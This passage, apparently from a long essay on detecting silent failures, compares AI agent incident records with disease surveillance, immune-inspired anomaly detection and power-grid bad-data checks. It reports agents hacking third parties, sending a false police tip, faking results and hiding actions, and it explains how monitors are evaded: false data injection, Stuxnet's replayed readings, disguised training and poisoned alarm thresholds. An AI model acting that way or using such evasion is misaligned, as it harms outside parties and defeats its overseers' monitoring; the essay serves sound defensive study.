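Users often notice ordinary software faults. Between early August and early September 2025, three unrelated technical faults made Claude's answers worse. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained stray characters or broken code, and the system picked poorer responses more often than it should have. Anthropic's internal checks did not catch the faults right away, and its engineers identified them only after numerous complaints, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. By late August, developers were comparing bad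 answers on Reddit, X and YouTube.

Those developers were doing informally what a supplier with pooled figures could have done properly. But some also suspected Anthropic of secretly swapping or slowing down its models, which the company denied.

Nobody was waiting for the agents' output in the capture-the-flag evaluations, so nobody was disappointed by it. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a person could have intervened partway through. After a run ended, its transcript was one of well over a hundred thousand. The victims were the people most likely to notice, but they would have had to recognise an intruder who used valid passwords and left after about a day.

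Companies that routinely monitor their services also depend on people to notice failures. In a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Human reports are much more dependable for these services than for an agent working unsupervised overnight, because the services have customers who complain.

### From recognition to disclosure

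News reports often give a single delay, from the start of a failure to its public announcement. This includes both the time before anyone noticed the failure and the time between noticing and announcing it. Better monitoring shortens the first period, but the second depends on decisions about disclosure, legal advice and sometimes legal requirements.

Anthropic's incidents took much longer to recognise than to disclose afterwards. The company announced the three July discoveries six days after making them. The false tip took 72 days to find, nine more to reach the police and another two to reach the public, so it went unrecognised for 87% of the time before disclosure. Philadelphia's police called the delay in "detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. The January incident went unrecognised for at least six months and was disclosed between 9 and 39 days after it was recognised.

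An incident can even become public before the developer knows its AI was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it.

All of this relies on dates that the companies chose to give. A company can look more prompt by giving a later date for when it recognized a failure, for instance by counting from a finished analysis rather than from an engineer's first worried message. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but the police made the date of 28 September public by repeating what Anthropic had told them. An independent investigator would want to see the internal messages.

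Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI systems, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents did harm their operators had not intended. As of 30 October it held 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026, with a median of 70 days from the first act to disclosure, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* One technology executive told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years", and that the right delay should depend on the type of incident and the time needed to fix the weakness. But if the other companies resemble Anthropic, most of the 70 days passed before they noticed the incident, so they did not choose most of the delay.

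### What the collections count

In Manifold's count, a security control caught 11 of the 59 incidents, or about 19%. Manifold profits when people think their controls are inadequate. Its figure might still be right, but it depends on choices that someone with other interests could make differently. For example, the police website's spam filter blocked the false tip without alerting anyone, which could be counted as a catch or not. Reclassifying five incidents as caught would raise the share to 27%.

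What counts as one incident is just as unclear. Anthropic treats four attacks by Opus 4.7 on one company as a single incident, so its four incidents comprise seven runs. Twenty visa applications could be one incident or twenty. Anyone compiling a ledger has to choose, and the choice can change the median lag, because the same lag is counted either once or many times.

Most of Manifold's entries also lack details needed to tell which kinds of monitor would have worked. IT Brew reports that only 24% include a full account of the root cause, and 12% include the exact model and version of the agents involved.

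METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is another collection, and it is unusually open about how it was compiled. An AI agent searched public documents, and METR included every individual incident that the documents described in enough detail. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes alongside new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Companies taking part in a METR assessment shared two more anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which is reasonable because their results would reflect the tests more than ordinary use.

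Seven times as many of those public incidents came from Anthropic as from OpenAI, probably because Anthropic publishes long system cards with many examples, not because its models misbehave seven times as often. An organisation's record seems worse when it looks harder and publishes more, and a company that never looked for incidents would have none on record.

For a May 2026 report by METR, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes faking results or hiding what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This kind of access gives outside investigators more information than press releases do, but companies can still share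 only what they have noticed.

In another classification, 19 of 36 public incidents were counted as silent. The share among all failures is probably higher, because an incident becomes public only after somebody notices it. Researchers can avoid relying on public incidents by studying one system from the inside, as in a study of 22 failures in a production agent system. Such a study is more detailed but less broad, because other systems may fail in quite different ways.

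### How the date of a search changes the lag

These collections all omit failures that nobody has found. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or did not report. Leaving out undiscovered failures also makes the average recorded lag too short, because a failure that takes a long time to find is more likely to be still undiscovered when someone compiles the list.

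An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose ten failures begin on the first day of every month for a year. People find half of them after one month and the other half after ten months, so the true average lag is 5.5 months. A list compiled on 31 December would include the 55 quick discoveries from January to November, but only the ten slow ones from January and February. The average lag on the list would be about 2.4 months, and slow discoveries would make up 15% of the entries instead of half. The autumn failures would look especially reassuring, because every one on the list took just a month to find.

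A search through old records has the opposite effect, because it finds many old failures on one day and they all get long lags that reflect the date of the search. If Anthropic had searched the right transcripts in early February, the January incident would have had a lag of a few weeks at most, though the failure and the evidence would have been the same. A company's first big search will therefore tend to make its detection look very slow, and regular searches afterwards will make it look much faster, even if the company adds no new alarms.

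Nobody can say which distortion is larger in the 2026 incidents without knowing how many failures remain undiscovered. The incidents also aren't independent evidence. All four of Anthropic's break-ins came from the same misconfiguration and the same partner, and a single search found three of them. The disclosures also came in batches, on 30 July, 9 September and 9 October, and the Los Angeles Times noted that OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September. A jump in the number of incidents that autumn may be due more to companies searching than to agents misbehaving.

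Searches that find no serious failure rarely make the news or get added to lists of incidents. After an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) reported on 31 August that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated monitors reading transcripts of recent internal evaluations. They found that models had used various misconfigurations, but found no case where this compromised a system outside the test environment. Without a record of such searches, including how many runs each one covered, a list of 59 incidents can't show whether agents fail often or rarely.

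## What biological surveillance and immune systems teach

Epidemiologists, like anyone compiling a list of AI incidents, have records only of the cases somebody noticed. Many infected people never see a doctor, and many who do don't get a laboratory test. Health agencies have therefore developed ways to look for disease that don't depend on a diagnosis, and most of these have a fairly obvious counterpart in computing. Computer scientists have also borrowed from the immune system, which protects one body and has to distinguish what belongs there from what doesn't, whereas a health agency watches a whole population for signs of disease.

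### Symptoms and sentinel sites

Symptom surveillance means counting complaints before anyone knows their cause. An agency might track how many people come to emergency departments with a fever and a cough, and investigate when the number is unusual for the time of year. This can reveal a disease before laboratories can test for it. The nearest equivalent in computing is counting support tickets, refund requests or complaints on Reddit. The faults in Claude came to light in roughly this way in 2025. However, this method misses errors that users don't notice, such as a wrong figure that looks right.

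A sentinel site is a clinic that agrees to report every case of certain symptoms by a fixed method, and often to send samples to a laboratory. A few hundred careful clinics can be more useful than thousands of careless ones, because a change in their figures is more likely to reflect a change in the disease. A software supplier could copy this by recruiting a panel of customers to check a random sample of outputs against an independent source every week.

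How big the panel must be depends on how early it has to catch a failure. If a share p of all customers has the failure and the panel has s randomly chosen members, the chance that at least one member has it is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^s

A panel of 300 customers has a 95% chance of including at least one who is affected by a failure that hits 1% of customers, but only a 3% chance if the failure hits 0.01%. Raising that 3% to 95% would take a panel of about 30,000. These figures hold only if panel members are typical customers. Volunteers probably look after their systems better than average, so a panel of volunteers could miss failures that mostly affect neglected systems.

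### Sequencing sewage

Many viruses pass from infected people into sewage whether or not those people feel ill, so one sample can cover a whole town. Scientists identified poliovirus in sewage as early as 1939. Many wastewater programmes test for a list of known pathogens, much as a malware scanner searches for known code. Untargeted sequencing instead reads a random selection of the genetic fragments in a sample, so nobody has to decide in advance what to look for.

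Nearly all the genetic material that untargeted sequencing reads from wastewater is irrelevant to tracking human viruses. *Sequencing the wastewater virome*, a review, cites a study called *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses*, in which researchers could assign fewer than 0.6% of the reads (sequenced fragments) to viruses, even after steps to remove bacteria. Most viruses in sewage infect bacteria or plants rather than people. The study used about 300 million pairs of reads per sample, which was enough to show that particular viruses were present but too few to track their genomes reliably. A cheaper targeted test could also have shown that the viruses were present.

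Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, estimated how many reads it would take to catch a virus early. They combined 481 samples from four earlier studies with estimates of how many people in each area had each of 11 viruses. This gave them a conversion factor B, which is the virus's share of all reads divided by the share of people who catch it that week. They count a virus as detected once T of its reads have turned up in total, typically 100. If c is the share of people who have caught the virus so far, their model comes to roughly:

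reads needed per week ≈ T / (B × c)

In the data from Northern California, about one read in four million came from SARS-CoV-2 when 1% of people caught it in a week, so B is about 0.000024. Detecting a similar virus by the time 1% of people have had it would take about 430 million reads a week. Detecting it at 0.01% would take a hundred times as many reads and give warning 6.6 doublings earlier. The table shows the estimated yearly cost for one site.

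| Source of the data | Detection at 1% infected | Detection at 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Northern California | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Southern California | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Ohio | $11.8 million | over $1 billion |
| Northern California, enriched | $69,100 | $69,100 |
| Southern California, enriched | $101,000 | $287,000 |

"Enriched" means that the laboratory first used molecular probes to capture about 40 known respiratory viruses. This makes detection far cheaper if the dangerous virus is one of the 40, but Grimm and colleagues warn that it may make unexpected viruses harder to find.

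The number of reads needed varies greatly with the place and the method. For the same virus, the estimate from the Ohio data is about 600 times the estimate from the Northern Californian data, and the researchers suspect differences in the sewers and in laboratory methods. The kind of virus matters even more. In Southern California, SARS-CoV-2 needs about 2,000 times as many reads as norovirus, which spreads through faeces. *What is the functional reach of wastewater surveillance for respiratory viruses* reports a similar result from Louisville, where gut bacteria dominated the data and a respiratory virus that was common among the city's patients barely showed up.

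These calculations cover viruses that scientists already know how to recognise, and a truly new one could be harder to find in the data. The group that made them, now called SecureBio Detection, announced the work in *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe*. It wants to build early-warning systems of this kind, but its estimate of over $1 billion a year for a single site suggests that it isn't overselling them.

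### Sampling outputs across many organisations

The computing counterpart of a sewage sample is a pooled sample of traffic or outputs from many organisations. The choice of sample matters as much as it does for viruses, because network traffic can reveal an agent connecting to a machine it shouldn't, but will probably never reveal that an agent got a sum wrong.

The same arithmetic applies here, except that the errors are harder to recognise than a virus's genes. In the earlier example, 75,000 companies each process 1,000 invoices a day. If the faulty update has reached only 1% of them and adds one error per 1,000 invoices, it spoils one invoice in 100,000 across the whole pool. If those errors were as recognisable as a virus's genes, checking 10 million invoices, which the companies together process in about three hours, would turn up about 100 of them.

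But one wrong invoice looks much like another. The program gets about 1% of invoices wrong anyway, so the same sample would contain about 100,000 ordinary errors, and chance alone moves that number up or down by about 300, which would hide the extra 100. The increase would clearly stand out only after about 900 million invoices, which is every invoice from every company for 12 days. Sewage monitoring has the same difficulty. *Versatile wastewater monitoring of pathogens and antimicrobial resistance* notes that detecting a change depends partly on how common the organism already is. *E. coli* made up about 1% of the reads in every sample, so a small increase in it would be easy to miss.

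Computers have an advantage here, because the supplier can label every record. If each invoice carries the program's version number, the supplier can compare the 750 updated companies with the rest. On the first day those 750 would make about 8,250 errors instead of the expected 7,500, when chance accounts for a variation of only about 90. Nobody can sort a sewage sample by the person it came from. (The mixing does protect people's privacy, though, and a supplier may have no right to read its customers' invoices.)

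It is also hard to know how sensitive the monitoring is. Grimm and colleagues could estimate B because they had separate figures for how many people were infected. By definition, silent failures come with no such figures. *Metagenomic analysis of sewage for surveillance of bacterial pathogens* describes a release experiment, which avoids this problem. Researchers put known amounts of a test bacterium into a city's sewage twice, a week apart. They detected it both times, but the method was three to four times as sensitive the second time. A company could likewise plant known errors among its invoices and count how many its monitors catch. It should probably do this more than once, because the sewage results differed so much within a week.

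### Negative selection

The immune system can react to germs that the body has never encountered, partly because of a process called negative selection. The body makes T cells, a type of white blood cell, with largely random receptors, and then destroys those that react to its own proteins. In principle, the survivors react only to foreign material.

Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994) used this to detect altered files in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls it the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer, though he later worked with Forrest and so is not a neutral judge. The program cuts the protected data into short strings called "self", generates random strings, and discards any that match self. The rest become detectors. If a detector later matches something in the protected data,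 either the data or the detector must have changed.

In a toy example from the paper, the data to protect are the 16 bits 1011011100110000. Splitting them into groups of four bits gives the self strings 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. Two strings match if they agree in at least two neighbouring positions.

- The random string 1000 agrees with 0000 in its last three positions, so the program discards it.
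- 1100 agrees with 0000 in its last two, so that goes too.
- 1101 never agrees with a self string in two neighbouring positions, so it becomes a detector.

Now suppose a virus changes 0011 to 0001. The alarm goes off because 0001 agrees with the detector 1101 in its last two positions. If the virus changes 0011 to 0010 instead, the alarm does not go off. Working through all 16 possible strings shows that 1101 is the only valid detector. It catches eight of the twelve foreign strings. The other four (0010, 0110, 1000 and 1010) go undetected because none of them agrees with 1101 in two neighbouring positions. *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection* calls such strings "holes". In the terms used earlier, a hole is structural blindness for this matching rule. An attacker who knew the holes could use them to avoid detection.

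For longer strings, Forrest and colleagues worked out the cost. Let m be the probability that two random strings match, S the number of self strings and R the number of detectors:

chance of missing a random change = (1 − m)^R

random strings to generate = R / (1 − m)^S

The first formula doesn't contain S, so a fixed number of detectors can protect any amount of data equally well. With 32-bit strings and m of about 0.05, 46 detectors should miss about 9% of changes. In the second formula, S is an exponent, so the number of random strings needed grows exponentially with the amount of data. Protecting 8 strings takes about 69 random strings, while protecting 128 takes more than 33,000. Real programs need fewer random strings than random data does. For a small program of 655 strings, and a slightly stricter matching rule, the formula implies about 100 million random strings for ten detectors.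 The researchers needed only about 7,300, and the ten detectors caught a real virus in all 100 trials.

### Learning a program's habits

A file can be intact while the program in it does something harmful. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, therefore redefined self as a program's normal behaviour. They recorded system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as "open" or "read". For each call, they noted which calls followed it one, two and three places later. Suppose a normal run is:

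open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

If a later run has "open" in fourth place instead of "mmap", four of its 18 pairings never occurred in the normal run, so the program is 22% abnormal by this measure.

The main test was on sendmail, a program that delivers e-mail. The researchers sent 112 varied messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct pairings. They then attacked the program. With a longer window of calls, between 0.3% and 5.3% of the pairings in successful attacks were new. In an accidental loop, where two mail accounts kept forwarding messages to each other, 2.3% were new. This is encouraging because it shows that the method can catch a fault no attacker caused.

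Normal sendmail scored zero only because the researchers had built the profile from the same messages, so the result did not test for false alarms. Forrest and colleagues also expected to miss an intruder who used someone else's account. The agent that found a payroll password in the earlier example would be such an intruder, since the payroll program would behave normally while serving the wrong user.

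*Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) added profiles recorded from real use. What counted as normal depended heavily on the place. *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 2008) reports that only 29% of the system-call sequences a printing program produced at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also occurred at the University of New Mexico.

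### What went wrong, and what came next

Negative selection performed poorly on real network traffic. In *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System*, Kim and Bentley used about 20 hours of computing time to generate 1,000 detectors. The detectors caught less than 16% of each set of intrusions and flagged 12.6% of the harmless traffic. At the 2% base rate used earlier, about 2.5% of such alarms would be real, barely better than picking cases at random. Kim and Bentley calculated that catching 80% of intrusions in just 15 to 20 minutes of a small part of the traffic would take about 644 million detectors, which the same computer would need 1,429 years to generate.

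Stibor began his doctorate hoping to build an intrusion detector with negative selection, and ended up recommending against it. In *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection*, Stibor (2006) complained that researchers kept comparing versions of negative selection with one another and never with established statistical methods. Stibor, Mohr and colleagues (2005) had made such a comparison a year earlier in *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?* The version they tested needed examples of both normal and abnormal data to be accurate, while a one-class support vector machine, a standard method that draws a boundary around normal data, needed only normal examples. Needing abnormal examples is a serious disadvantage for a method whose main attraction was finding failures nobody had seen before.

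Elberfeld and Textor partly solved the scaling problem in *Efficient Algorithms for String-Based Negative Selection*, showing that a program can build a compressed version of the full detector set without exponential computation. The 1,429 years therefore come from generating detectors at random, which is avoidable. Textor (2012), in *A comparative study of negative selection based anomaly detection in sequence data*, argued that poor performance had led many researchers to dismiss the method before these faster algorithms existed. But a compressed set has the same holes as the original, and speed doesn't help if the strings leave out whatever distinguishes an attack. Kim and Bentley thought that matching neighbouring bits was too crude for network traffic, and suggested using negative selection only to discard detectors that react to normal activity. This amounts to testing a new alarm on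 known harmless data before switching it on, which is good practice regardless of the biology.

System-call monitoring lasted better, and Sana Security sold a product based on it. But attackers learned to disguise themselves. In one published attack, researchers hid eight harmful calls among 128 that did nothing, so the whole sequence looked normal. Later systems also checked the data passed with each call, or the place in the program that made it, and some used statistical models. Forrest and colleagues cite a comparison in which the choice of test data affected the results much more than the choice of model, so the model may matter less than one would expect.

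Other researchers analysed the program's code instead of learning from its behaviour, and allowed any sequence the code could produce. This method never raises a false alarm, but it permits functions that exist in the code and should never run. Knight Capital's failure came from such a function. The old trading function was a legitimate part of the program, so a model based on the code would have allowed it, while a profile of recent behaviour would presumably have flagged it within seconds.

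### Where bodies and computers differ

Wastewater monitoring detects outbreaks earlier, but doctors would usually discover them anyway once enough people fell ill. There are exceptions, such as HIV, which spread for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. Silent computational failures may usually go unnoticed for a long time too. If a monitor misses one, there may be no later check to catch it, so having some detector for each kind of failure matters more than detecting it early.

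Unlike living things, software can also be copied exactly. An investigator who has one copy of a malicious package can compute a short fingerprint and use it to find every identical copy in storage. But a supplier can also change every copy of a program overnight. Forrest and colleagues recognised in 1996 that "self" seems to change more in a computer than in a body, because people install updates and change their habits. A detector trained on last week's version may raise alarms about everything on the day of an update, when a new fault is most likely. AI agents are even harder to monitor this way, because their normal behaviour changes with every task.

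Computers can keep a full record of what they did, which gives investigators an advantage over epidemiologists. Nobody can sequence last January's sewage unless someone froze a sample, but Anthropic could still read January's transcripts in August. Operators can also pause a suspicious program, so a false alarm does less harm than its biological equivalent, an autoimmune disease. One of the Forrest group's later systems slowed programs down instead of stopping them, and slowed them further with each cluster of anomalies. Restoring a machine from a clean copy is easier than curing a patient, but it doesn't undo a payment or a false tip to the police.

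### Monoculture

A field of genetically identical plants can die of a single disease, and a population of identical programs has a similar weakness. The Slammer worm could infect about 75,000 machines because they all had the same flaw. In 1996 Forrest and colleagues blamed the vulnerability of networks partly on their uniform software and partly on the uniform methods protecting it.

Their remedy was to give each site different detectors. In one of their 1994 experiments, a set of 100 detectors missed a one-character change 24% of the time. If five sites each had their own random set, the chance that all five would miss the same change would be 0.24⁵, or about 0.08%, compared with 24% if they used identical detectors.

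This calculation assumes that the detectors' mistakes are independent. If 10% of failures leave nothing that any of the detectors can recognise, adding more sites will not bring the miss rate below 10%. Five companies that use the same AI model to read transcripts are much closer to having one detector than five, and different models trained on similar data probably miss some of the same failures too.

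Varying the software itself is harder to justify. Each extra version needs its own testing and repairs, and faults in a rare version may last longer because fewer people use it. Uniform software also makes failures easier to find by comparison, since a difference between two customers' error rates is better evidence of a failure if both run the same program. Variety seems most valuable against self-copying attacks, which need the same weakness in every victim. For accidental faults, a staged release offers some of the benefit with little extra work, because for a few days the supplier can compare customers on the new version with customers on the old one.

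## What monitoring of power grids and other physical systems teaches

Power grid operators can often tell that a meter is wrong without a profile of its normal behaviour. Electricity obeys physical laws, so the reading on one line limits what the readings on neighbouring lines can be. If the sensors are independent and one fails, its reading will usually conflict with the others. The laws connecting the readings stay the same even if a new power station or a heatwave changes every reading on the grid.

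### How a grid exposes a bad meter

Meters report to a control centre, where software works out what is happening across the whole grid. Engineers call this state estimation. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the usual simplified version:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown quantities that describe the state of the grid, and e is the list of meter errors. H is a table of numbers that converts any state into the readings that perfect meters would give. The software looks for the state x̂ that fits the actual readings best, giving accurate meters more weight:

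x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W contains the weights, which are 1 divided by the variance of each meter's error. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the part of the measurements that the best estimate can't explain. The software raises an alarm if the overall size of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, is above a threshold τ.

Suppose line A brings power to a junction, and lines B and C carry it away. Ignoring small losses, the flow in A must equal the flows in B and C added together. The true flows are 100, 60 and 40 megawatts (MW), but the meter on B is faulty and reads 72. There are three readings and two unknowns, the flows in B and C. If all three meters are equally accurate, the best estimate spreads the 12 MW discrepancy evenly:

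| Line | True flow | Reading | Best estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 104 | −4 |
| B | 60 | 72 | 68 | +4 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 36 | +4 |

The residual's overall size is √(4² + 4² + 4²), or about 6.9 MW. If the meters' errors have a standard deviation of 1 MW, a threshold of 1.96 MW would produce a false alarm 5% of the time, so 6.9 MW is far too large to be due to chance.

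The three residuals are the same size, so they don't show which meter is faulty. The Post Office's auditors likewise couldn't tell which figure was wrong when the cash and Horizon disagreed. A second meter at the far end of line B, reading 60, would identify the faulty one. The residuals would then be −2.4 for A, +7.2 for the faulty meter, +2.4 for C and −4.8 for the new meter. The software could discard the reading with the largest residual (after adjusting for how much each one normally varies) and repeat the calculation, and the three remaining readings would agree perfectly.

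This method doesn't work without spare readings. If there are only as many readings as unknowns (m = n), some state will fit the readings exactly, and the residual will be zero however wrong they are. Grids therefore have many more meters than the minimum. A standard test grid with 300 nodes has 1,122 meters for roughly 300 unknowns.

### False readings that agree

The residual test detects bad readings only when they conflict with good ones. Liu and colleagues showed in 2009, in the first version of their paper, that an attacker can avoid the conflict. At the junction, the attacker could add 12 MW to the readings on both A and B. The readings would then be 112, 72 and 40, which balance, so the control centre would accept 12 MW that don't exist.

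The general method is to choose the error c that the estimate should contain, and add Hc to the readings. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the residual becomes:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the same residual as before the attack. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) points out that the attacker can choose any c. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because it would produce the same number of alarms with or without the attack.

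In simulations of the 300-node grid, Liu and colleagues could usually put a chosen false value into one unknown by changing just 10 of the 1,122 meters. A real attack would be harder because the attacker would need to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance, and to alter readings from meters that are often in guarded substations. Operators might also notice something odd, since they have forecasts of how much power customers will use and would doubt a very large false change, according to *Impacts of Bad Data on the PMU based Line Outage Detection* (2015).

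The equation above only approximates how power flows, but a more accurate model doesn't remove the weakness. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) found that residual tests can fail even with the full alternating-current equations if the false readings are physically possible. They recommend adding defences that don't depend on whether the measurements agree.

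One such defence is to secure some of the meters. Securing only the meter on A wouldn't be enough, because the attacker could raise the reading on B by 12 MW and lower the reading on C by 12 MW. But if any two of the three meters are secure, their readings determine the third flow, and a false reading on the remaining meter will show up. Similarly, the operator of a whole grid only has to secure enough meters to determine the state of the grid without the others.

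### Stuxnet

According to Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, an early version of Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop to hide its attack. The control-room screens and any alarm software received these old values while the real pressure in the centrifuges rose.

The values agreed with one another because they were all real readings from a little earlier. Extra sensors would not have helped if they had reported through the same infected controller. A pressure gauge with its own wiring and display might have helped if someone had checked it. A check for repetition might also have worked, since real readings contain random noise and shouldn't repeat exactly every 21 seconds.

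Some physical evidence reached the outside world, but it was hard to interpret. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant* describes a major problem in one part of the plant between November 2009 and late January 2010, which directly affected at least 11 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges). But up to 10% of the centrifuges broke each year anyway. Langner says that one controller could oversee 984 centrifuges, so at that rate about eight of them might break in an ordinary month. He cautions that the problems at Natanz in 2009 could have had a completely different cause.

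Someone submitted a sample of the early version to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was, and it stayed hidden for years. Langner thinks it might never have been discovered without a later, less stealthy version, which investigators found in 2010. A physical trace therefore doesn't guarantee detection, especially where equipment often breaks.

The fast16 malware, whose main components date from 2005, seems to have applied a similar idea to pure calculation. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) reports that the malware altered high-precision calculation software as it ran, and spread between machines. Its apparent aim was to make every computer in a facility produce equivalent wrong results. An engineer who suspected an error and repeated the calculation on a colleague's computer would have got the same wrong answer. To expose the error, the engineer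 would have needed a clean machine elsewhere or a problem with a known answer.

### Invariants that someone has to design

Data don't obey a conservation law. If 12 MW disappears from a power line, it must have gone somewhere, but a program can change a bank balance from £500 to £5,000 without changing anything else. Many systems also store each fact only once, so there are only as many measurements as unknowns (m = n) and nothing to compare the fact with. Designers who want the equivalent of a residual have to create an invariant and keep enough spare records to check it.

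Double-entry bookkeeping is an old example. When a customer pays off a £500 debt, the bookkeeper records £500 more in cash and £500 less owed by the customer. Every transaction has two equal sides, so the totals of the two sides must match across all the accounts. If the bookkeeper writes £50 on one side by mistake, the totals will differ by £450.

The books still balance if the bookkeeper writes £50 on both sides, which is the accounting equivalent of adding Hc to the readings. A fault that enters a £500 payment twice, as in the Horizon example, can also leave the books balanced if it duplicates both sides of the entry. Counting the cash would reveal the discrepancy. A bank statement can do the same for a company's accounts because another organisation produces it.

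Designed invariants can be stricter than physical ones. Meters are never perfectly accurate, so a grid operator has to tolerate small residuals, and Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this tolerance to do more damage. Two correct ledgers should agree to the penny, so the threshold can be zero. (The comparison has to allow for timing, because a payment may reach one ledger a few seconds before the other.)

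Designed invariants are easier to break than physical laws. A careless software update can remove a check or stop one of the ledgers from recording anything, whereas nobody can switch off the conservation of energy. A designed invariant also covers only what its designer thought of. Balanced accounts, for example, don't show whether a payment was approved. In the earlier example of an agent that used a found password to open the payroll system, a useful invariant would be "every payroll login matches an approved request", but someone would have to record the approvals first.

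The junction is a good guide to how many records to keep. Suppose an agent's transcript lists 40 requests to an outside website, but the company's network gateway counted 43. At least one record is wrong, but it isn't clear which. If the website's owner also counted 43, the transcript is probably incomplete. Three records give little protection if the agent can edit all of them, so there should be at least one that the agent can't edit. They also give little protection if two are copies of the third.

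### Power as evidence of computing

Every calculation a computer performs uses electricity, and almost all of that electricity becomes heat. Researchers have recently studied these physical traces because governments may one day agree to limit AI training. Inspectors would then need to tell whether a data centre was secretly training a model or only running inference, which is the ordinary use of a finished model.

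The easiest signals to collect come from the GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine built-in measurements, including power, temperature and the volume of data moving to and from the chip, once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy overall, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. Accuracy also fell in some cases on unfamiliar hardware, and classifiers trained on a consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs.

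Even a classifier with these good results would raise many false alarms if hidden training were rare. If only 1% of runs were training, its recall of 98.9% and false-positive rate of 3.06% would give a precision of about 25%.

The built-in measurements have the same weakness as the screens at Natanz, because software under the operator's control reports them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

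They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, and tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed small training updates into a lot of inference, and the classifier caught it only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

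All of these classifiers learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used anomaly detection instead, with a model that had seen only permitted work. The test used one H200 and 23.4 hours of recordings. The monitor caught all 188 episodes in which training took turns with permitted inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. (A single alarm is a very shaky basis for a rate, so the real number could be far higher or lower.)

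Kimpson also studied how the monitor itself could fail. When the recordings of permitted work left out the idle state, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, which made it useless, but the problem was obvious. A more dangerous failure occurred when the recordings used to set the alarm threshold included some training. Adding 18 five-second pieces of training to 340 pieces of permitted work raised the threshold so much that the monitor missed every part of one hidden training run. This failure was harder to notice because the monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work.

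The natural way to check for this is to run some known training and see whether the alarm goes off. Here it would have gone off more than 99% of the time, because undisguised training still scored above the raised threshold. Planted errors test a monitor well only if they are as hard to detect as the failures it is meant to catch. The same is true of fake errors that a company plants among its invoices.

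### From one chip to a whole site

An inspector may not be able to put a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, examined what a single power meter on a whole facility could reveal. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. A program that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second.

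These results come from simulated data, and the researchers had no measurements from a real facility to check them against. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the 288 five-minute periods in a day would produce about three false alarms. Combining the evidence from a full day reduced the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% per run, while still catching 87% of runs with the best disguise. But the method detects a rhythm rather than training itself. Some ordinary work has a similar rhythm, and a large battery between the chips and the meter could smooth it out.

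Power is a less reliable indicator of how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, found that the energy an A100 GPU used per operation varied about 25-fold, depending mainly on the format of the numbers. The same amount of energy can therefore run a few operations that each use a lot of it or many that each use little. In the terms of the grid example, the inspector has only one reading from which to work out several unknowns.

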